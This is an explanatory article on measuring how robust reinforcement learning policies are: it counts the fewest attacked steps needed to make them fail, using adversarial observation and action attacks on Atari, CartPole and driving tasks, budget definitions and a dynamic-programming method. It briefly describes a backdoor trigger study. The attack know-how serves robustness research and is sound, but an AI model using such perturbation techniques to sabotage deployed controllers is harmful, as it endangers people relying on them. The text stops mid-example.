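# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement learning policies by the number of attacked steps needed to make them fail

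## How a trained policy is attacked at run time, and what counts as failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses the next action based on the current situation. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. A policy that plays a video game or steers a robot chooses hundreds or thousands of actions in a row. An attacker may be able to make it fail by interfering at only a few of these steps, for example by tampering with its camera image. The smallest number of attacked steps that makes the policy fail is one way to measure its robustness. Researchers began to limit and count attacked steps in 2017, at first on Atari games.

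The policy under attack is the *victim policy*. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so attacks on the learning process, such as poisoned training data, are out of scope. An *attacked step* is a time step at which the attacker changes what the policy observes or which action the environment carries out. The *failure condition* is the event specified as failure, such as a crash or a lost life. The *minimum step count*, written k*, is the smallest number of attacked steps with which some attacker can cause that event.

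### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward rule. At each time step, the policy π chooses an action a in the current state s. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability and samples one at random.

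An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n steps in the future is multiplied by γⁿ. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy chooses every action. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return from state s if the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after that.

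The policy's action values, Q, give the expected loss from a single attacked step. If the policy would choose action a in state s and an attacker causes b instead, the loss is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), provided the policy runs undisturbed afterwards. The losses from several attacked steps do not simply add up, because the first attack changes the states in which the later ones occur.

CartPole is one of two small tasks that recur in this literature. A pole is hinged on a cart, and the policy has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Farama's *Cart Pole*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of test tasks, specifies that the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and earns +1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre,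 or after 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500.

Pong is an Atari table tennis game in which the policy moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. Farama's *Pong* lists six actions and a default observation of a colour image, 210 by 160 pixels. Each point won adds 1 to the return and each point lost subtracts 1. Matches are played to 21, so the return ranges from −21 to +21. The policy here receives only images of the game, not its internal state, and most attacks alter what the policy receives without changing that state.

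### How a small change to the input changes the action

The field began with the experiments that Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Their networks received the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Each decision therefore had 28,224 input numbers, and an attacker exploits this large quantity.

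Suppose the network were linear, with output g(x) = w · x, where x is the input and w the list of weights. An attacker who may shift every input by at most ε raises the output most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so the perturbation is η = ε · sign(w). The output then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, the rise is about 28 times the average absolute weight. Changing 28 typical pixels from black to white would have the same effect, but this attack changes no pixel by more than a thousandth of the brightness scale. In a policy, such a shift can raise the score of a bad action above that of the good one, making the paddle move down when it should move up.

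Real networks are not linear, but many are nearly linear over short distances. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers, replaces w with the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. Games don't provide a right answer for each move. According to *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the victim policy is optimal, so the action it rates highest counts as correct and the attack pushes away from that action. DQN trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest value. A hard choice of the maximum has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so for DQN they turned the Q-values into probabilities before computing the attack.

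FGSM takes only one gradient step, so it needs little compute but is fairly weak. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark library, iterative attacks, which take many smaller steps, often do more damage than single-step ones. FGSM also pushes the policy towards any other action, although the attacker would prefer the worst one. A better attack may therefore succeed at a time step where FGSM fails, so a count made with FGSM can easily be higher than k*.

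The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one input. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of inputs changed. The *per-step bound* ε is the largest perturbation size, in a stated norm, that the attacker may use at any single step.

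Huang and colleagues set the limits for three of these norms to match the size of a uniform shift of every input by ε. For ε = 0.001, this gives an ℓ2 limit of 0.168 and an ℓ1 limit of about 28. The ℓ1 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on about 28 inputs, and in one Pong example the best use of this allowance was to draw a fake ball below the real one. The ℓ∞ attack at the same ε changes each input by only 0.001, which disappears when the image is converted back to the screen's format, because screens store brightness in 256 levels about 0.004 apart. An attacker therefore couldn't deliver this perturbation by altering the screen and would have to change the numbers between the screen and the network.

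Computing a gradient requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has them has *white-box* access. An attacker without them has *black-box* access. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of black-box access. In the first, the attacker knew the training method and network design but not the random starting weights. In the second, the attacker didn't know the training method either. In both versions, the attacker trained a substitute policy on the same game, computed perturbations for the substitute and applied them to the victim. The return fell less when the attacker knew less, but even the second version did significant harm in most games.

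The attacker's access to the policy also affects the count. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that attacks designed against policies trained with one method, A2C, still work on policies trained with other methods but must be applied more often. Since k* refers to the best possible attacker, white-box access is the natural setting for measuring it.

### Where the attacker interferes

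An *observation attack* alters the policy's input without changing the environment's actual state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate it with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading. The car is in state s, but the policy receives a different state ν(s) and chooses an action suited to that one. The environment then applies that action in s. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such a perturbation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's action.

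Other attackers change the action after the policy has chosen it. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) studied two forms of this attack in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α, which they liken to a sudden push. In the second, the adversary mixes a disturbance into every action, like a constant force. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also studies the second, additive form, under an ℓ∞ bound.

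In a *forced-action attack*, the idealised extreme, the attacker replaces the policy's action outright and always succeeds. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, assumed such an attacker, who could induce the action with the lowest Q-value in any state. They wanted to measure only how much harm a wrong action does in the task, whereas an observation attack also tests how easily false inputs mislead the network. For a policy without memory, a forced-action attacker can reproduce whatever an observation attacker achieves by attacking at the same steps, so the forced-action k* is never larger than the observation-attack k*. The difference between them measures how much protection the network's resistance to false inputs provides.

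Researchers also change the environment's transitions, for example by making limbs heavier, reducing friction or making surrounding cars drive faster. The line between these attacks and action attacks is partly a matter of classification. Tessler and colleagues proved that their random replacement of actions is a special case of choosing the worst transition rule and reward from a set, and Schott and colleagues class action attacks as changes to the dynamics. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise divides the field into observation and dynamics attacks. An attack's duration matters more for counting than its category, because a change of mass or friction normally lasts the whole episode, which leaves no separate attacked steps to count.

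### Every step under attack: the experiments of 2017

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C, the last two of which adjust a stochastic policy directly. For each combination of game and method, they trained from five random starts and kept at most three of the best policies. They averaged the return over ten episodes.

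In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, and DQN policies tended to be more vulnerable than the others. *RoAd-RL* credits this work with the first systematic demonstration that such policies are vulnerable, but Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir, who published earlier the same year, with showing it first for DQN.

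Huang and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation but disturbed the input at every time step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) named this tactic the uniform attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The *attack rate*, attacked steps divided by all steps of the episode, was therefore always 100 per cent, so the results cannot be used to determine how few attacked steps would have been enough to make the policy fail. Each step in these games lasted four frames, because the software repeated the chosen action for that long. One wrong decision therefore governed four frames of play, and a step count from a setup with a different repeat would not be directly comparable.

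### Why an episode differs from an image

Lin and colleagues objected that the uniform attack treats an episode as a set of unrelated images. They showed a Pong rally in which a perturbation at step 25, with the ball far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward, while one at step 84, with the ball about to arrive, changed the action from "up" to "down" and lost the point. Attacking at every step also increases the risk of detection. Choosing which steps to attack is hard, and a separate literature covers rules for doing it. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack, which for a full CartPole episode is a number with 151 digits.

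A policy's errors also affect the states it encounters later, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph receives the next one unchanged. In CartPole, a wrong push makes the pole lean a little further and changes every later state. The policy may right the pole within a few steps, which wastes the attack, or the lean may persist until one more wrong push brings the pole down. The value of an attacked step to the attacker therefore depends on what came before it and on how well the policy recovers, neither of which is visible in a single observation.

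An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label. Many of a policy's wrong actions don't reduce its reward, so Lin and colleagues measured an attack's success by how much it reduced the policy's reward.

### Which event counts as failure

Failure can be defined in several ways. One is a terminal event, such as the pole falling, the car crashing or the player losing a life. Another is a return below a threshold, such as half the policy's normal return. Behzadan and Hsu use the most demanding condition, the maximum loss of return. They define *adversarial regret* as the return without attack minus the return under attack, and look for the fewest attacked steps that maximize this regret.

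In CartPole, an attack can cause the terminal event but little regret. If the pole falls at step 480, the return is still about 480 and the regret about 20. Maximum regret requires the pole to fall as early as possible. Behzadan and Hsu observed that their attackers struck mostly in the first steps of the episode. They read this as contradicting Lin and colleagues, who, by their account, held that attacks near the end state work best. The failure condition explains much of this early timing. When every surviving step earns a reward of +1, an attacker who wants the maximum loss has to begin at once, whether or not the early states are the fragile ones. An optional setting in Farama's *cart pole* rules gives a reward of 0 for an ordinary step and −1 for the step that ends the episode. With that reward and no discounting, an early fall and a late one produce the same return.

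The Pong rally shows how much the definition of failure can change the number of attacked steps needed. Suppose a policy wins every undisturbed rally, and therefore every match by 21 to 0, but one well-timed attacked step, like the one at step 84, always makes it lose the point.

| Failure condition | What has to happen | Attacked steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy loses a point | One missed ball | 1 |
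| The return falls by half or more | 11 lost points (final score 21 to 11, return +10) | 11 |
| The policy loses the match | 21 lost points before it has won 21 | 21 |
| Maximum loss of return | The first 21 rallies all lost (return −21, regret 42) | 21 |

The same policy has a k* of 1, 11 or 21, depending on the failure condition. The current standard version of Pong also sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, so an attacked step that loses the rally in one run may not lose it in the next. The failure condition then has to state how probable the event must be.

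The last two rows match only because of the assumption that each rally takes one attacked step. If some rallies take two or three, an attacker who only wants the policy to lose the match can let it win up to 20 of them and attack other rallies instead. An attacker who needs the maximum loss has to spend the extra steps on every one of them.

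## What an attack budget can count

A minimum step count is meaningful only with a limit on what the attacker may do at each attacked step. An attacker who can replace the whole camera image will usually need fewer steps than one who can shift each pixel by a thousandth of the brightness scale. The *attack budget* limits the number of attacked steps in an episode, the size of the perturbations, or both. A budget of 4 may therefore mean four attacked steps in one paper and a total amount of perturbation in another.

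### Limits on the number of attacked steps

Lin and colleagues wrote the limit on attacked steps as a list of on-off switches. In an episode of L steps, the switch b_t is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation at step t and 0 if not. The policy receives s_t + b_t · δ_t, where s_t is the true observation and δ_t is the perturbation. The attacker chooses every b_t and δ_t to make the expected return as low as possible, under the constraint

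Σ b_t ≤ Γ

The cap Γ on attacked steps is a whole number much smaller than L, the number of steps in the episode. Because there are 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack, Lin and colleagues did not try to find the best set exactly. Instead, they attacked whenever the policy's preference for its best action exceeded a threshold. They therefore reported the attack rate that each threshold produced, not a value of Γ.

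The attack rate is the number of attacked steps, Σ b_t, divided by the episode length L. It allows comparisons between episodes of different lengths, but the attack itself can change L. If four attacked steps make a CartPole policy drop the pole at step 20, the attack rate is 20 per cent. If another attacker uses four steps and the policy survives all 500 steps, the rate is 0.8 per cent. The successful attacker has the higher rate only because its attack ended the episode early. When the failure condition ends the episode, a count is easier to interpret than a rate.

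Rounding can also distort a rate. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) trained an attacker whose reward falls as its attack rate rises. They rounded the rate, expressed as a fraction, down to one decimal place, so attacking 9 per cent of steps is penalised no more than attacking none. They also tracked the share of attacks that changed the policy's action. This share is useful alongside a step count because an attacked step uses up part of Γ even if the policy's action stays the same.

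Instead of capping the number of attacked steps, a test can attack each step with the same probability p, as Tessler and colleagues did when they replaced actions at random. In a run of L steps, the number of attacked steps varies around an average of pL. With p = 0.02 and 500 steps, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3. A random attacker cannot save attacks for the steps that matter. If failure requires wrong actions at four particular steps in a row, an attacker with a cap of four can attack exactly those steps. Independent attacks with p = 0.2 have only a 0.16 per cent chance of hitting all four.

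Attack probabilities are more useful for training a policy than for finding the fewest attacked steps that make it fail. Li and colleagues cite work by Behzadan and co-authors, who added attacked observations to the training data with probability 0.2 or 0.4 and obtained DQN policies that performed normally afterwards.

### Limits on the size of each perturbation

A cap on attacked steps does not limit how much the attacker may change at each one. One option is to also cap the number of input features, such as pixels, that the attacker may change, which is an ℓ0-norm limit. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) tests such attacks on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing 0.01 per cent of the input clearly worsened the play of all four policies in the study. On an input of 28,224 numbers, this would be about three numbers. The study also reports that perturbing only 1 per cent of frames was enough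 to fool the DQN policy completely.

When the ℓ0 norm is applied to actions instead of pixels, it counts the altered actions. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an ℓ0 limit on the actions in CartPole. The policy takes one action per step, so in a forced-action attack the number of altered actions in an episode equals the number of attacked steps.

The most common limit is a bound ε on the size of the perturbation at each step, typically in the ℓ∞ norm, as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The bound applies to each step separately, so an attacker who attacks all 500 steps of an episode may use the full ε 500 times.

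The value of ε depends on the units of the input. *CIVA* (2026), an attack on policies that learn an internal model of their environment, uses pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, the ε of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used would be 0.255. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets ε in the raw units of each sensor, so the budget is specific to each environment.

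The same ε can affect some inputs more severely than others, even within a single task. In CartPole, a bound of 0.1 on every input lets the attacker misreport the cart's position by about 4 per cent of its failure limit, but the pole's angle by almost half of its limit of 12 degrees, or 0.21 radians.

Many recent attacks limit both the number of attacked steps and the size of the perturbation at each step. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) tested such attacks on driving policies in a traffic simulator. The car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights or merge onto a main road, in episodes of at most 30 steps. The attacker could perturb the policy's input at Γ of these steps, by at most ε in the ℓ∞ norm. The figures below are for a policy trained with PPO, a common training method, and an attacker that learned by imitating earlier successful attacks.

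| Per-step bound ε | Cap Γ | Left turn: collision rate | Left turn: average attacked steps | Merging: collision rate | Merging: average attacked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 3.53 | 16% | 3.93 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 4.82 | 53% | 6.14 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 69% | 3.45 | 8% | 3.94 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 83% | 4.35 | 46% | 6.36 |

In the left turn, raising either limit led to more collisions. The two limits can also partly replace each other, since four attacked steps at the larger ε did about as much as seven at the smaller one. In merging, a higher cap on attacked steps helped the attacker a great deal, but doubling ε reduced the collision rate. A larger ε cannot weaken the best possible attacker, because it still allows every smaller perturbation. The drop must therefore come from the imitated attacker's poor choices or from chance variation between runs. Fan and colleagues call this attacker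 suboptimal, so its collision rates are not necessarily the highest that each budget permits.

They also scored each attack by multiplying its collision rate by e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of attacked steps. At the same collision rate, each extra attacked step lowers the score by about 5 per cent. In the left turn with ε = 0.1, the score is 0.58 for a cap of four and 0.67 for a cap of seven, so the increase in collisions outweighed the penalty for the extra attacked steps. The factor 0.05 is a free choice, however, and a higher one could reverse this order.

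### Totals over an episode

A limit on total perturbation size applies to all the perturbations in an episode combined. Let e_t be the size of the perturbation at step t, with e_t = 0 where the attacker does nothing. The ℓ1 total is the sum of the e_t, and the ℓ2 total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The attacker can divide the total among the steps in any way. Researchers who prove guarantees often use totals because a certificate for a total covers every such division.

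If an attack makes k perturbations of equal size e, the ℓ1 total is ke and the ℓ2 total is e√k. The attacks in the table all have the same ℓ2 total, with the size of each perturbation measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Attacked steps | Size of each perturbation | ℓ2 total | ℓ1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Four perturbations of 0.5 and sixteen of 0.25 have the same ℓ2 total, but the sixteen have twice the ℓ1 total. An ℓ2 total favours many small perturbations, because squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller.

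The same formulas convert a per-step bound into a total. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) gives an ℓ2 total of ε√L for an attacker who uses the full ε at each of L steps. For a 500-step episode, this is about 22 times ε, whereas the ℓ1 total is 500 times ε. If at most Γ steps can be attacked, the ℓ2 total is at most ε√Γ and the ℓ1 total is at most εΓ. If ε is an ℓ∞ bound on n inputs, each perturbation can have an ℓ2 size of up to ε√n, so the ℓ2 total is at most ε√(nΓ). For ε = 0.001, 28,224 inputs and 100 attacked steps, this limit is 1.68.

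These conversions give upper limits and work only from a count to a total. As the table shows, a total of 1.0 can come from different numbers of attacked steps. Recovering the count also requires knowing how large a perturbation must be to change the policy's action.

### Why equal totals can do unequal harm

Suppose a policy without memory chooses among a few fixed actions, and only perturbations of size m or more can change its action. If m = 0.4, four perturbations of size 0.5 can change four actions, while sixteen of size 0.25 change none. If m = 0.2, the sixteen smaller perturbations can change sixteen actions.

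If changing an action takes a perturbation of at least m, an attacker with a total perturbation budget of B can change at most B/m actions under an ℓ1 limit and (B/m)² under an ℓ2 limit, rounded down. With B = 1 and m = 0.4, the attacker can change two actions under ℓ1 and six under ℓ2. With m = 0.2, the attacker can change five and 25. A training method that doubles m would therefore roughly halve this maximum under the ℓ1 limit and quarter it under the ℓ2 limit, even though the trained policy is the same in both cases.

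In practice, m varies from step to step, as does the harm of a wrong action. The attack in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accounts for this. Before attacking a step, the attacker compares the Q-value of the action it could induce with that of the policy's best action. It attacks only if the difference exceeds a preset threshold, which saves its budget for the critical steps.

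The argument about m does not apply to continuous actions. If a policy sets an engine's thrust, even a small perturbation will usually change the thrust slightly, and small errors can build up over many steps.

### One budget over time and over several actuators

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues tested this case with attacks that add a disturbance directly to a continuous action. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), the attacker knows the policy's network and can simulate the environment. A simple version of the attack, which they call myopic, has a separate budget b for each step and ignores what it might do later. A look-ahead version has a single budget B for a window of H steps and works as follows:

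1. The attacker simulates the next H steps and computes a harmful disturbance for each, using the policy's own outputs as a stand-in for the return.
2. It scales down the sizes of these disturbances until their total fits within B. This gives each step its own share of the budget, which may be zero.
3. Within each step, it divides the share among the dimensions of the action, such as vertical and sideways thrust.
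4. It applies only the first disturbance to the real policy, subtracts its size from B and plans again for the remaining steps.

The attacker receives a new budget for each window, so B limits the disturbance within a window rather than over the whole episode. With B = 4 and H = 5, a 300-step episode contains 60 windows and allows a total disturbance of 240.

The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a game where the policy lands a spacecraft using one vertical and one sideways control. Lee and colleagues attacked a policy trained with PPO, using a budget B of 3, 4 or 5 and a window H of 5 or 10 steps, with ten episodes per setting. The myopic attack had a budget of b = B/H at each step, so its disturbances had the same total per window. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return. With B = 5, the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe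 one. Extending the window to ten steps generally weakened both attacks, because the same budget had to cover twice as many steps.

The two attacks had equal budgets only in ℓ1. Five disturbances of 0.6 and a single disturbance of 3 have the same sum, but their ℓ2 totals are 1.34 and 3. An attacker who concentrates the disturbance in fewer steps therefore uses a larger ℓ2 budget. Part of the look-ahead attack's advantage could disappear if the budgets were matched in ℓ2 instead.

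Lee and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing the budget B over time. Scaling in the ℓ1 norm reduced many shares to zero and left a few strong disturbances. Scaling in the ℓ2 norm produced weaker disturbances at nearly every step, and these did more harm. They explain that pauses let the policy recover. After a short attack on the vertical thruster, for example, the lander could fire it again in time to avoid a crash. This explanation is plausible, but the ℓ2 version also applied more disturbance in total, which may account for part of the greater harm. In one Lunar Lander episode they plot, the ℓ1 version stopped disturbing the policy at step 30, while the ℓ2 version stayed strong throughout.

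How the disturbance is divided among the controls indicates where a policy is weak. In Lunar Lander, most of the disturbance went to vertical thrust. In one episode the lander touched down, rose again and hovered until the end, which burned fuel and lowered the return. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot with four motorised joints, the left hip received the most disturbance in most episodes.

The same budget had very different effects on different tasks and policies. With B = 2, even the myopic attack considerably reduced the return of the simulated robot Half-Cheetah, but it changed little for Walker, another simulated robot. Attacking the PPO policy for Bipedal Walker required a higher budget than attacking one trained with DDQN, a variant of DQN.

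### Scattered, periodic and consecutive attacks

Under a step cap, the attacker can usually choose which steps to attack, but some tests fix the pattern. In a 500-step episode, 50 attacked steps can be chosen freely in more than 10^69 ways. If they must be consecutive, there are only 451 possible blocks, and if they must fall on every tenth step, there are ten possible starting points. Free choice includes all of these block and periodic patterns, so the number of steps either kind of attack needs is an upper bound on k*.

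*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests world-model policies, which learn an internal model of how their environment behaves, by perturbing frames in fixed patterns: every frame, every nth frame, only the first half of the episode, or only the second half. Attacking the first half also tests whether the policy recovers once the attack stops. The paper reports that early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful.

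Periodic attacks have been suggested as a way to find the lowest attack frequency that destabilises a policy. That frequency is not the same as k* divided by the length of the episode, because a periodic attacker can only attack steps whose number is divisible by n. With n = 10, it misses steps 11 to 19 even if one of them decides the task. More frequent attacks aren't always stronger, either. An attack on every fourth step includes step 8, which an attack on every third step misses.

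The attack in *CIVA* runs from an onset step to the end of the episode, so the attacker's only timing decision is when to begin. For a given onset, the number of attacked steps rises if the policy survives longer, even though the attacker makes no further decisions about timing.

### Time to failure

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) counts consecutive attacked steps in a study of backdoors, where an attacker tampers with training so that a policy later misbehaves when it sees a signal. The paper defines *time to failure* as the number of consecutive states that must contain the signal before a catastrophe occurs. The signal was a three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of the latest frame, and the catastrophe was the loss of a life. Starting from a random state, the researchers inserted the square into every state until the policy lost a life. Tampering with training is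 outside the scope of k*, but one can make the same measurement on any victim policy by using computed perturbations instead of the signal.

A policy's time to failure under attack is informative only when compared with its time to failure in undisturbed play. In Breakout, three backdoored policies lost a life after an average of 24, 26 and 20 states with the signal, and after 660, 621 and 741 states without it. A normally trained policy lasted an average of 723 states with the signal and 613 without it. Both of its averages have standard deviations above 360, so the difference gives little reason to think that the signal helped or harmed this policy. Without the comparison, 723 states could be mistaken for impressive robustness, although the policy loses a life after roughly that long with no attack.

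Kiourti and colleagues note that about 20 states pass between one paddle hit and the next, so the backdoored policies typically lost a life within about one flight of the ball. Much of that time may be waiting, since a policy can only lose a life when the ball comes down. A few wrong moves at the right moment might have been enough. For a given starting state, time to failure is therefore an upper bound on the number of attacked steps needed, and the actual number may be far lower.

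The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the catastrophe in the definition with "complete failure". This is a stricter condition, because a Breakout player has several lives and can lose one without failing completely. The survey also describes this metric and two others from the original paper as too narrow to measure robustness in general, and calls for standard benchmarks.

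### How long a step lasts

The length of a time step is a setting of the software or the controller. CartPole's simulator advances by 0.02 seconds per step, so the policy acts 50 times a second and a full episode lasts ten seconds. Atari games run at about 60 frames a second. Huang and colleagues used frame skipping, repeating each action for four frames, so the policy makes 15 decisions a second and one wrong decision lasts about 0.07 seconds. Without frame skipping, an attacker would have to cause four wrong decisions in a row to move a paddle the wrong way for the same length of time.

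A robot's control frequency also changes the number of attacked steps needed to make it fail. Suppose a balancing robot falls after a wrong push lasting 0.08 seconds. That push takes four attacked steps at 50 decisions a second and eight at 100, even though the network's weights are the same. The attack rate over a fixed period and the attack's duration in seconds don't change. The conversion between steps and seconds is less exact for scattered attacks, because a faster controller has more chances to correct an error between two attacks.

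Perturbation totals also depend on the number of steps per second. A constant perturbation of size 0.1 that lasts one second has an ℓ1 total of 5 at 50 steps a second and 10 at 100. Its ℓ2 total rises from 0.71 to 1.0. Similarly, if each state in the Breakout experiment had covered half as many frames, the ball's flight would have taken about 40 states instead of 20, and the time to failure, measured in states, would have roughly doubled.

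Memory also makes attacked steps harder to count. The Atari policies that Lin and colleagues attacked receive the last four images as input. If an attacker changes this input at one step, just before it enters the network, the next input is clean. If the attacker changes the newest image before the system stores it, the altered image remains in the input for four decisions. This is one attacked step if we count altered images, but four if we count altered inputs. In a world-model policy, the false observation also enters the policy's internal memory, where it can influence actions long after the attacker has stopped.

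## The minimum number of attacked steps, defined and computed exactly

The value of k* depends on the start state, the type of attack and the failure condition, as well as on the policy. The type of attack determines the set B(s) of actions that the attacker can cause in state s. In a forced-action attack, B(s) contains every available action. In an observation attack with a per-step bound ε, it contains every action that the policy would choose for some false input within ε of the true one.

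Suppose first that the policy and environment are deterministic. An attack is then a list of steps, with an action from B(s) for each. The minimum step count k*(s) is the length of the shortest list that makes the policy fail when the episode starts in state s. It is 0 if the policy fails without any attack, and infinite if no attack makes it fail.

CartPole episodes start from slightly different random positions, so a policy has a separate k* for each start. The lowest k* describes the worst case. For the typical case, the median is safer than the mean, because one start with an infinite k* makes the mean infinite.

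For an observation attack on a neural network, finding every action in B(s) requires checking every false input within ε, which is rarely possible. A gradient-based search finds only some of the actions in B(s), so it gives an upper bound on k*. If the policy has no memory, the forced-action count gives a lower bound.

### The damage curve

Lin and colleagues limit the number of attacked steps, which leads to the opposite problem of finding how low an attacker can make the return within that limit. Let W_k(s) be the lowest return that an attacker can force from state s with at most k attacked steps. The *damage curve* plots W_k(s) against k. It starts at the policy's undisturbed return, W_0(s), and never rises, because an attacker who is allowed more steps doesn't have to use them all.

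Suppose the damage curve of some policy has these values:

| Attacked steps allowed (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 100 | 95 | 90 | 0 |

The curve solves both problems. With a budget of two attacked steps, the attacker can push the return down to 90, an adversarial regret of 10. If failure means a return below 50, the first point under this threshold is at three attacked steps, so k* = 3. If failure means a return below 93, k* = 2. For a threshold τ, the rule is

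k*(s) = min{ k : W_k(s) < τ }

Many experiments report the return at a single budget, which is often not enough to determine k*. For example, a policy with a return of 90 after two attacked steps could collapse completely after three, or only after thirty.

If the failure condition is an event such as a crash, one can set the return to 0 if the event occurs and 1 otherwise. If nothing is random, the damage curve then stays at 1 until it drops to 0 at k*.

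The damage curve can also measure something other than return, such as safety cost. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of policies trained to respect safety limits. Their attacker maximises an expected safety cost while keeping the loss of task reward within a tolerance. In their experiments, the safety cost rose sharply while the reward stayed close to normal. Such an attack looks harmless if only return is measured, so the failure condition has to refer to the safety cost.

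### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Dynamic programming finds W_k without listing all 2ᴸ possible attack schedules. It solves the last step of the episode first, then works backward to the first.

Suppose the attacker has k attacks left in state s. There are two options:

1. The attacker leaves the step alone. The policy takes its own action π(s), earns the reward r(s, π(s)) and reaches a next state s′. The attacker still has k attacks.
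2. The attacker causes another action b from B(s). The policy earns r(s, b) and reaches a different next state, s_b. The attacker has k − 1 attacks left.

The attacker chooses the option with the lower total return, so

W_k(s) = min{ r(s, π(s)) + W_k(s′), min over b in B(s) of [ r(s, b) + W_{k−1}(s_b) ] }

The values on the right-hand side are for an episode with one fewer step left. At the end of the episode, W_k is 0 for every k. When k = 0, only the first option is available, so W_0 is the policy's ordinary state value.

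This works because the attacker's best continuation depends only on the current state, the time step and the number of attacks left, so the computation needs to find it only once for all attack histories that lead to the same combination. If the policy has memory, the state must also include the contents of that memory. For the Atari policies described earlier, this includes the last four images and any changes the attacker has made to them.

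When the failure condition is an event, k* is also the length of the shortest path from the start to a failure state, where each step that follows the policy has length 0 and each attacked step has length 1. Model checkers, programs that verify properties of finite models, can do this kind of calculation for small tasks.

The main obstacle is the number of states. Dividing each of CartPole's four inputs into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million grid cells. With one entry for each combination of cell, step and budget, 500 steps and budgets from 0 to 10 require a table of about 34 billion entries. Computing them all is feasible, but the result is exact only for the grid, not for the game itself. An Atari policy that receives 28,224 pixels with 256 brightness levels each has 256^28,224 possible inputs, a number with about 68,000 digits, so no program can list them all.

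If k* is small and the simulator is deterministic, trying every schedule may be easier than building a table. CartPole has two actions, so each attacked step allows only one wrong action. There are about 20.8 million ways to attack at most three of 500 steps, and a computer can simulate them all from a given start. Allowing a fourth attacked step raises the number to about 2.6 billion. For larger budgets and harder tasks, researchers train an attacker to estimate k*.

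### Three walkers with the same count

Suppose a walker starts at cell 0 in a row of cells numbered 0 to 3, with a cliff at cell 3. It cannot move back past cell 0. Each attacked step moves it one cell towards the cliff. At all other steps, it follows one of three policies: stand still, retreat one cell or retreat two cells. The return is 0 if the walker falls before the end of the episode and 100 otherwise.

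The recursion gives the following lowest returns, provided that at least three steps remain in the episode:

| Attacks left | Walker at cell 0 | Walker at cell 1 | Walker at cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
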